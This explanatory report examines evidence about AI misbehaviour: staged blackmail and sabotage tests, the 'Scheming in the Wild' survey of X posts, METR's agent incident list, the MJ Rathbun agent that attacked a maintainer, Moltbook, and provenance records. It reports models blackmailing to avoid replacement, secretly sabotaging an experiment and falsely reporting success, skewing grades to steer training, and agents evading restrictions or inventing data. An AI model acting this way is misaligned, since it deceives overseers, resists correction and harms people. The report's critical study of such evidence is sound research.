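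It also refers to "hundreds of iterations" of prompts. As with the unreported tests in *Tremblay*, the 96% rate does not show how many earlier versions produced no blackmail. The commentary suggests measuring how long it takes people to elicit the behaviour, which would help fill that gap.

The researchers did publish their code, including the emails. Willison found a note in its change history that read "better murder prompt". Because the code is public, readers can examine what the models received line by line, as they could not with the TaskRabbit story, and judge for themselves how leading the scenario is.

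### The case studies of summer 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. That result should also be quoted with its scenario. Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero after training on similar situations, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

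That report mainly covers a new set of invented scenarios, which its summary calls "early warning signs", "not real-world incidents". In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional project at Google DeepMind to remove certain internal representations from a model. It zeroed out the files that would have done this and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the fictional project leader asked direct questions.

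Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Ten of the 11 other models never interfered secretly. But a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, and the researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warned readers not to use the rates to rank models. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but not in the run the researchers chose to describe in detail.

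The scenario supplied Gemini's objections to the experiment. Gemini read in a workplace chat that it had complained twice, and continued from there. Someone could accurately quote this report as showing that Gemini sabotaged an experiment it had objected to, but the quote would leave out where the objections came from.

Some other case studies address the 2025 criticisms more directly. In a scenario about leaking a safety result, the researchers told the program playing the human characters never to suggest going outside the company. Claude Opus 4.5 still steered a hesitant employee towards doing so.

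They also ran a controlled experiment in which a model graded transcripts of another model refusing its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. Reversing the warning cut that to 16.7% on the same transcripts. Keeping the original warning but defining "non-compliant" more strictly cut it to 6.7%. A report that an AI "falsifies 86% of its grades" would therefore need to include the fact that the definition was loose.

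Lynch and colleagues published all the transcripts and acknowledged that their simulations did not perfectly replicate real deployments. Other researchers have tried to make simulations more realistic by continuing from existing sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge compares a test transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic. A third of the real sessions also contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify the test by misbehaviour alone. Evidence from agents in actual use also has weaknesses, including missing prompts.

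### Reporting a staged test in one sentence

A fair sentence about the June experiment could read: "In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair in 96 of 100 runs, after researchers had left it no other way to avoid replacement." It gives the model and year because later versions behave differently. It also includes the number of runs, the fictional victim and the model's limited options. The fictional company's name and the goal of American competitiveness can appear later in the article, which should link to the full prompts.

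A headline has less room, but "AI blackmails fictional boss in test that left no other way to avoid shutdown" would fit in most newspapers. Readers need the word "fictional" to know that nobody received the blackmail email. "Test" alone would not be enough, because tests can affect real people. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models sent a false tip to the police during testing.

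## Scheming in the Wild: screenshots and shared links as data

In the blackmail tests, the researchers had every prompt, but critics could object that they had staged the result. Evidence from ordinary use avoids that objection, though the prompts are often missing. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to gather such evidence on a large scale by searching X for screenshots and shared links in which users showed AI systems acting covertly or against the user's intentions. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

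Besides scheming itself, "Scheming in the Wild" counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or misaligned (contrary to what the user or developer wanted). An agent that openly deletes the wrong files can qualify, so the total can include incidents that involved no secret plot.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Step | What the researchers did | What remained |
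|---|---|---|
| Collection | Searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screen | Had a cheap language model discard posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 read the text in the images and score the evidence from 0 to 9, keeping scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
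| Removing duplicates | Grouped posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The broad search words included "lie", "delete" and "wtf". The first model had instructions to keep anything borderline, while Claude had instructions to be conservative. Removing duplicates was essential because 112 of the 895 posts concerned a single case of an agent deleting someone's emails.

Some duplicates remain in the count. *Scheming in the Wild* reviewed every group of three or more posts, and split one group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. The paper describes one of the five as a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two as later reports of deletions already in the group. The earliest, from October 2025, appears to describe a database deletion that had made the news in July. The total therefore partly reflects when people posted rather than when the incidents happened.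 A few such errors matter little among 698 incidents, but the paper did not review groups of two.

### What a score of 5 means

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

To score 5, a post needs a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation has to be more plausible than a mundane one. The post also has at least one of three weaknesses: the evidence is "only partial", the behaviour is fairly minor, or there are "some credibility concerns". The published totals don't separate these weaknesses, so readers can't tell how many of the 516 rely on partial transcripts.

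A post scores 4, and is excluded, if the evidence is incomplete, the context is unclear or an innocent explanation remains plausible. "Partial" evidence, which scores 5, differs little from "incomplete" evidence, and about three-quarters of the included incidents scored 5. With a cut-off of 6, the total would have been 182.

Others tend to omit this detail when they repeat the number. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) states that the study "documented nearly 700 real-world cases", but does not mention that most of them only just qualified.

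### Fakes, exaggeration and missing context

*Scheming in the Wild* expects some posts to be misleading because users might fake a screenshot, exaggerate events, mistake an ordinary error for scheming, or present a laboratory test as real use. The main safeguard against all four was the instructions given to Claude, which told it to exclude jokes, memes and promotional posts because these are more likely to contain fakes. Behaviour the user had deliberately engineered normally scored 0, and unclear context lowered the score. The researchers also looked into the background of some incidents themselves, and the paper suggests contacting the people who posted as a further step.

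Instructions like these can help Claude detect missing context only when the post shows signs of it. A screenshot that starts mid-sentence is obviously incomplete, but one cropped neatly between two messages looks complete, as does one from a conversation where the decisive instruction was in a system prompt. For scores of 7 or more, Claude had to consider whether a sceptical AI safety researcher, "seeing only this post", would find the incident genuine, but such a researcher would want to see the rest of the conversation first.

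One screenshot in the study shows a summary of Claude's reasoning, which another model writes for users. The summarising model appears to refuse to summarise a passage because it contains obfuscated text, and adds, "I understand what you're testing". "Scheming in the Wild" presents this as a possible case of one model trying to deceive another, but acknowledges that it could not verify this. The screenshot does not include the user's messages. If the user had asked Claude to work with encoded text, the same refusal could have appeared without any attempt at deception.

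Other examples rely on what the AI said afterwards. One agent "admitted" to a "control bias" when its user confronted it. Another invented data to make a repair look successful, then said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". These explanations are weak evidence, like ChatGPT's claims about itself in the Walters chat. The invented data is much better evidence, because the user could check it.

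Even a full transcript can make an agent look disobedient when it was not. In a long session, an instruction such as "never delete anything" may have dropped out of the model's context while remaining on the user's screen. *Scheming in the Wild* acknowledges that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "is inherently blurred".

### Checking the scores

The authors tested the scoring on 52 posts. They chose some that showed each kind of behaviour and some that showed none. Two expert reviewers scored every post, and so did nine language models, three times each. The authors measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

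κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 3 and 6 counts nine times as much as one between 3 and 4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus, usually the average of their scores, was 0.77, the highest of the nine models.

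The result suggests that Claude applied the scale about as consistently as an expert. It does not show that Claude scored better than a person, even though 0.77 is higher than 0.70. An average of two people's scores smooths out their individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than either person alone. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also inflates the winner's result.

A test this small can't measure rare mistakes, which could matter a great deal in this study because only about one in 205 of the posts that reached Claude scored 5 or more. If Claude had wrongly given such a score to one in a thousand of the posts that did not deserve it, about 180 of the 895 posts with those scores, or a fifth, would be errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that language models rating incidents can occasionally invent details and can bunch their scores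 in a narrow band.

A more basic limit of the check is that the reviewers and Claude all worked from the same posts, with the same gaps. If a user had cropped out a request for a robot villain's speech, they might all have agreed on a high score for the post. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to obtain the full conversations behind a random sample of the incidents and score them again.

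### Can a shared link be doctored?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues trust shared links more than screenshots because links "cannot be doctored or faked". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* also promotes them as a replacement for screenshots. A link opens a page on the company's website, so a reader who checks the address has good reason to think the text is authentic. Anyone with the link could also expose an altered screenshot of the page.

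A shared link may contain only an excerpt of a conversation. When ChatGPT users share from the top of the screen, the link includes the conversation up to the time of sharing, but the share button on a single reply lets them share that reply alone.

A shared link can also hide the instruction that produced the answer. Suppose a user saves this custom instruction in ChatGPT: "If asked about the future of machines, reply only: Machines should replace humanity." The user then asks what place machines should have in the future, gets that sentence and shares the chat. The link opens a genuine page on OpenAI's website that shows a plain question and a hostile answer, both unaltered. Visitors do not see custom instructions, so they would not know that the user had dictated the reply.

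With Claude, the same trick would work with an attachment. Shared links don't include files attached to the chat, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. A user could attach half of a film script, type "Continue", and share a page that shows the villain's next line but not the script. ChatGPT links can include uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, though this depends on the account and how the user shares the chat.

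Shared links can also change or vanish. A ChatGPT user can update a link to include later messages, and deleting the conversation removes the link, so researchers need to save a copy when they find one. Much of the behaviour in this study would have no link to save, because many of the examples come from coding agents, which often work outside a chatbot conversation.

Users and companies have fuller records. OpenAI includes custom instructions in the data export that users can download, for example.

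| Record | Visible messages | Hidden context | Unshown attempts | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Whatever is in the picture | Usually none | No | Not without another record |
| Shared link | The chat up to a certain point, or one reply | No custom instructions (ChatGPT) or attached files (Claude) | No | Yes, on the company's website |
| Data export | The user's saved chats | Custom instructions (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user deleted them or used another account | Only by trusting the user, who could edit the file |
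| Company log | The exchange, for as long as the company keeps it | Possibly the system prompt, retrieved documents, model version and settings | Yes, within the same limits | Only if the company or a court releases it |

A stranger can verify a shared link more easily than an export or a log, but either of those would better explain an answer. Signed records could make exports harder to alter.

According to the user in one case posted on X, Claude, working as a coding agent, wrote itself a message that ended "Please deploy", acted on it by putting a website live, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. A screenshot would show only that the user and the model disagree, so readers may need a log of where each message came from to determine who wrote it.

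### The 4.9-fold rise

*Scheming in the Wild* reports 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Because more people might have been discussing the subject, the paper compares this increase with two other counts. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Relative to the posts that passed the first screen, incidents still rose about 2.9-fold. The increase is also far too large to be explained by chance day-to-day variation.

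Several things other than the models' behaviour could have caused it. The monthly count is roughly a product of four quantities:

incidents = uses of AI × misbehaviour per use × share posted with good evidence × share that the scorer accepts

Only the second describes how models tend to behave. If use of agents had grown 2.5-fold and each of the last two shares 1.4-fold, the count would have risen 4.9-fold with no change in the models. These figures are invented, but use probably did grow. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, and several new coding models came out during the study.

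The comparison with the 1.7-fold rise does not solve this problem. An agent that deletes a database leaves clear evidence on the screen, while a chatbot's evasive answer is easy to explain away. As people move from chatbots to agents, a larger share of their complaints will come with convincing screenshots, even if models misbehave no more often.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting might explain the rise. They write that estimating how prone models are to scheming would require knowing how many times a model could have schemed but did not.

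The columnist Bordoloi tries to calculate such a rate by dividing 698 by 183,420 and concludes that AI systems do not scheme 99.61% of the time. This is a mistake, because the 183,420 are posts that a model had flagged as suspicious, not a sample of AI use. Bordoloi's suggestion to sample ordinary chats at random is better, but 100 users would be far too few. If the behaviour occurred once in 100,000 sessions, researchers would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

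Later counts also make a steady climb less likely. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the centre's continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. But the original study had found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen by about half by June before recovering, and July was at most a narrow record. Developers may have fixed some faults, or users may have tired of posting about them.

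The choice of source also affects the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. The observatory found twice that number on X in July alone. But it depends largely on software developers, who posted most of the year's cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The article also reports that most cases caused no significant harm.

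### The comparison with drug reactions

*Scheming in the Wild* defends its method by comparing it to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in the United Kingdom report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator can't be sure every report is right, but the reports are still useful together.

The comparison works well for detecting a problem. If twenty unconnected users report that agents found a way round a block on deleting files, and each report has a 30% chance of being accurate, the chance that at least one is accurate is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. That supports the claim in *Scheming in the Wild* that some behaviours known from laboratories also occur in real use. The calculation fails if the reports share a cause of error, such as a confusing message in one popular product.

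It works less well for measuring how common the problem is. Drug regulators can estimate how many people take a medicine, and can go back to the patient with questions. A Yellow Card also has space for the dose and any other medicines, which may have caused the reaction. For a chatbot, the equivalent details are the prompt, the standing instructions and the model version, but people posting on X don't have to include them.

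### METR's catalogue

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has assembled a much smaller collection. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. The list began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests of the models' abilities and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. A language model searched the public documents, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the finer grading.

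Each case has separate grades for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception. METR found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent's actions might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

METR has the transcripts of its own tests, so it can check what the agent was told. It has only a developer's short description for many of the public cases, which it warns makes them harder to grade. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. This reflects how much Anthropic publishes, and does not show that its models misbehave more than others. Developers also decide which cases to describe and have reasons to leave out the most embarrassing ones. X users have the opposite incentive, since an alarming screenshot gets more attention.

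Despite these different biases, the two collections contain much the same behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found many agents getting round restrictions to complete a job, but no catastrophic scheming. This agreement is better evidence that the behaviour is real than either collection alone.

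Neither collection can establish how often it happens. That would require counting cases in the companies' own records of ordinary use. The LessWrong post *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposed this kind of monitoring, with privacy protections, for both developers' internal use of their models and their customers' use.

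## MJ Rathbun and Moltbook: agents whose instructions are hidden

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. *Scheming in the Wild* apparently gave this incident its highest score. The public could read the post and the exchange that led to it, but not the agent's standing instructions, so readers could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack.

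The agent ran on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's instructions in text files. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes the main ones. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md is a compressed history, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md, which the agent can edit, into the model's context each time the agent starts, so the file works much like a system prompt.

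### The rejected code

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The volunteers who maintain it require a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. In February a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the task so that new programmers could learn from it.

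On 11 February the agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and put thoughts it imagined him having in quotation marks, such as "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" A second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listed next steps that included monitoring whether he "responds or doubles down". The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

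About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where people had read Shambaugh's account or the full GitHub discussion, which explained why the task was reserved for beginners.

Press coverage added a different problem when *Ars Technica* published an article on 13 February containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could "become part of a persistent public record". His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and generated plausible quotations instead, much as ChatGPT invented a complaint in *Walters*. Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, and retracted the article.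 It later dismissed the reporter, according to Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026). Showing more context could not have fixed these quotations, because they were fabricated.

### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". These instructions explain why the agent had a blog and why it replied to people without checking with the operator first.

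The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reproduces. Its instructions include:

- "Your a scientific programming God!"
- Have strong opinions, and "call things out".
- "Don't stand down", and don't let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you".
- Always support free speech.
- "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

The file doesn't tell the agent to attack anyone, and one line forbids behaving badly. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it had none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Still, an agent told to see itself as a god and resist intimidation is more likely to treat a rejection as an insult, so the attack is weaker evidence of how the underlying model behaves under neutral instructions.

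The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. One line of the denial reads, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond," which would look like a confession if quoted alone. The word "not" is probably missing, because the lines on either side are denials and the operator claims elsewhere to have given very little guidance.

Much of this account is unverified. The operator could post on the agent's blog, which shows that they controlled it but not who they are. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, so he could not see the operator's messages to the agent. The file could be invented, and the nearly identical copy on the agent's blog is little evidence against that, because the operator controlled the blog too.

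Even a genuine file might differ from the one in use on 11 February, because the agent could edit it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" or the line about free speech had appeared or changed. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company would have a complete log. German courts have held companies responsible for their chatbots' statements, but here nobody had publicly identified a responsible person.

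### Shambaugh's estimates

Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | The agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, in a style unlike the operator's |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could have sent messages at any time |
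| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people seemed to be posing as agents on Moltbook |

Under the first explanation, the operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh thought the truth was probably somewhere in between and did not divide the 75% between the two possibilities.

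His posts nonetheless open by stating that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. By his own estimate, there is a one in four chance that this is wrong. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* used more careful wording, calling MJ Rathbun "the alleged AI agent".

The account was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a long break, at regular intervals day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this timing good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It makes the third explanation unlikely, because hardly anyone could keep typing for two and a half days. But it barely helps to distinguish between the first two, because an operator could have sent one message, such as "write a post about what he did", and left the same public record.

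### Moltbook's viral posts

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

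Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Moltbook's database was also unprotected, so people could post as any agent.

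Even agents that wrote their own posts were following instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an agent joining Moltbook is told to download a checklist from the site at regular intervals and carry it out. Another file from Moltbook suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A screenshot of an agent musing about its existence would not show that suggestion. Li found that only 2.5% of posts closely matched the suggested topics, though a simple phrase search would miss looser influence.

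*When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that each operator's own files also determine an agent's beliefs, manner and subjects, and that the agent is therefore closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor. How tightly the files constrain an agent probably varies by operator.

### Li's timing test

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to find out which agents people were prompting. In Moltbook's first days, its instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post immediately would break the rhythm. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures how uneven the gaps between posts are:

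CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose the gaps between one agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours. The gaps differ from it by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the squares of those differences average 0.005. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.07/4.0, or about 0.02.

A second agent has gaps of 0.2, 9, 1 and 6 hours. Its mean gap is almost the same, at 4.05 hours, but the standard deviation is 3.62 hours and the CoV is 0.89.

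Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The first agent is clearly autonomous by this test, and the second falls in the mixed group between the two. However, for small samples, statisticians often divide the sum of the squared differences by one less than the number of gaps. That raises the second agent's score to 1.03, which would make it human-influenced. Li does not say which formula the study used, and the study included agents with as few as four gaps.

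The second version of the study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The test requires at least five posts per agent, which left 46,094 agents unclassified. Of the remaining 9,838, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

In this study, 54% of active agents posted at uneven times. Shambaugh cited the figure as the estimated share of Moltbook activity produced by humans "masquerading as bots," but it does not measure how much of the site's content came from people or whether anyone was pretending to be an agent.

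### The origins of the viral posts

Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six popular themes and found that none of these agents was clearly autonomous. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first hostile post about humans came from an agent with a CoV of 0.88, in the mixed group. Li could not classify the agents that first used the phrase "my human" or first mentioned a secret language.

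This is weak evidence of human prompting, because only 15.3% of the active agents counted as autonomous. If the four classified agents had been picked at random, the chance that none would be autonomous is (1 − 0.153)⁴, or about 51%.

The search for first posts was also crude. It treated the phrase "humans are" as hostility to humans, so "humans are kind" would match. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it typical of careful human writing, but a language model could easily produce such a post. An agent called Dominus probably posted it. Lewis found that Dominus had posted two comments on different threads 0.68 seconds apart. A program must have posted those comments, but that does not show who chose the subject of the earlier post.

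Li also inferred that hostile posts had depended on human effort, because they fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06% after a security breach forced Moltbook offline at the end of January. But the share of posts containing "my human", a phrase from Moltbook's own instructions, fell too. It dropped by a factor of 3.9, more than the share of posts about consciousness or Crustafarianism. A decline after the shutdown therefore doesn't show that people had been prompting the posts.

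The timing does not establish Li's claim that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", though it may well be true.

### Regular posts with a human author

Suppose an operator writes "Found a religion and recruit followers" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone for two weeks. The agent posts every four hours, so its CoV is close to zero. Li's test would class it as autonomous even though a person supplied the idea, because the test can detect someone interrupting the schedule but not someone writing the instructions beforehand.

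Elsewhere in the study, Li interpreted regular timing differently. Four accounts had produced 32% of the comments in the first stage of data collection. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li took this precision as evidence that one person was running all four with a script. That reading is reasonable, but it means regular timing can also be a sign of human manipulation.

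Changes to Moltbook's instructions provide better evidence of how much the instructions influenced agents. Around 1 March, the site rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48% after the change, but they had only four days of data from that period, so other causes are possible. They also found that advice in a reference file had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. For example, agents rarely upvoted comments, but did so slightly more often once the checklist told them to.

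### Irregular posts without a human

An unattended agent can also post at irregular intervals, which gives it a high coefficient of variation (CoV). Lewis lists several causes: another user may mention the agent and wake it early, the site may limit how often it can post, or the operator's laptop may shut down. The agent may also check Moltbook on schedule without posting.

The following invented agents all run without anyone telling them when to post.

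| Pattern | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours without a break | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts, at random, half the time | About 0.71 | Mixed |
| Posts every four hours for three days before a 44-hour shutdown and seven days after it | 1.09 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for two days, then every half-hour for five | 1.12 | Human-influenced |

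For the second agent, the long-run CoV is √(1 − q), where q is the chance that it posts when it wakes. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke.

The third pattern reflects the shutdown that Li studied. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown, so it may have counted as a very long gap for every agent that posted both before and after. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. A 68-hour gap would raise the third agent's CoV to 1.61.

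The fourth pattern reflects a change by Moltbook itself. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's 14 days, the site shortened the interval between visits in its checklist from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed the old instruction and then the new one exactly could look as though a person had taken over.

Researchers who ran their own agents on Moltbook for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) had similar interruptions. They scheduled a session every 20 minutes and restarted sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, when a server or the site's limits stopped them. Each agent completed about 400 of a possible 504 sessions in a week. The people restarting the agents affected the timing of the posts but did not dictate their content.

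Zerhoudi and colleagues also calculated CoVs for the 100 most active agents still running at the end of a 40-day period, and classed 99 as irregular. Yet most of these agents acted too fast for a person to have been typing, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They posted in rapid bursts with long pauses between them. These results show that fully automated agents often have irregular timing. They do not directly contradict Li's results, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and used a lower cut-off of 0.7.

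### Did the shutdown confirm the test?

Li had no list of agents known to be running unattended, so he or she used the shutdown as the main check on the method. Because Moltbook had reset every agent's login, a person had to reconnect each one. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li concluded that human-influenced agents had returned first, as expected if their operators were paying attention.

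Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li reports that autonomous agents made up 47.9% of those active in the three days after the restart, and attributes this to their resuming before human operators did. The two accounts conflict. The 87.7% figure may also be partly circular, because many agents that returned quickly had presumably posted before the shutdown, and the long gap would have raised their scores.

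The study's other checks, on the promotional language in an agent's posts and the type of account that owned it, did not help because neither was related to the agent's timing. Li acknowledges that the study took less than three weeks from data collection to manuscript and may contain errors.

Later researchers have mostly drawn narrower conclusions. Lewis accepts that highly regular posting is good evidence of automation but treats irregular posting as inconclusive. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) does not try to separate human from machine accounts and limits its findings to the text they posted.

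"Human-influenced" can also mean very different things. S1nth, an agent Lewis quotes, wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, a person decided when S1nth would post but not what it would write about. A timing test would not distinguish that instruction from an order to found a religion.

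## Provenance standards and rules for showing the prompt

Shambaugh could not find out which version of SOUL.md the agent's model had received on the day the agent attacked him. He might have been able to with a provenance record, which is attached data describing how and when a piece of content was made. Technical standards for these records exist, and European law now requires a basic form of them for AI output, but very few rules require anyone to show the prompt.

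### One reply described in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, adopted a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV in April 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out its data model. PROV has three basic categories, whose definitions appear in the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard:

- An entity is a thing of any kind, whether an object, a file or an idea, that has "some fixed aspects". Prompts and replies are entities.
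- An activity takes place over time and uses, changes or produces entities. One run of a model is an activity.
- An agent is "something that bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, companies and programs can all be agents, so PROV uses the word more broadly than people who write about AI agents do.

According to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, the relations that connect the three include use, generation, attribution and delegation, and people can write them in a readable notation called PROV-N.

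Suppose that someone on a scriptwriting website asks for the opening line of a robot villain's speech and gets "Machines should replace humanity." A short PROV-N record of that reply could contain these lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `entity(prompt)` | The user's request for a villain's line |
| `entity(system_prompt)` | The website's standing instructions |
| `entity(model_version)` | The exact version of the model |
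| `entity(reply)` | "Machines should replace humanity." |
| `activity(run)` | One run of the model |
| `agent(user)` | The person who asked |
| `agent(operator)` | The company behind the website |
| `used(run, prompt, -)` | The run used the prompt |
| `used(run, system_prompt, -)` | It also used the system prompt |
| `used(run, model_version, -)` | It used this version of the model |
| `wasGeneratedBy(reply, run, -)` | The run produced the reply |
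| `wasAttributedTo(prompt, user)` | The user is responsible for the prompt |
| `wasAttributedTo(system_prompt, operator)` | The operator is responsible for the system prompt |
| `wasAssociatedWith(run, operator, -)` | The operator is responsible for the run |

The hyphens stand for optional details, such as the time. The record can include or omit the full text of each entity, so an operator could disclose that a system prompt existed without publishing it.

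No line in this record attributes the reply to anyone. Adding `wasAttributedTo(reply, user)` would express roughly what OpenAI argued in *Walters*, while adding `wasAttributedTo(reply, operator)` would express roughly what the German courts decided about xAI and Google. The person writing the record could also list the model as an agent instead of an entity. PROV permits all of these, and as the prov documentation notes, two people can make valid but conflicting records of the same thing.

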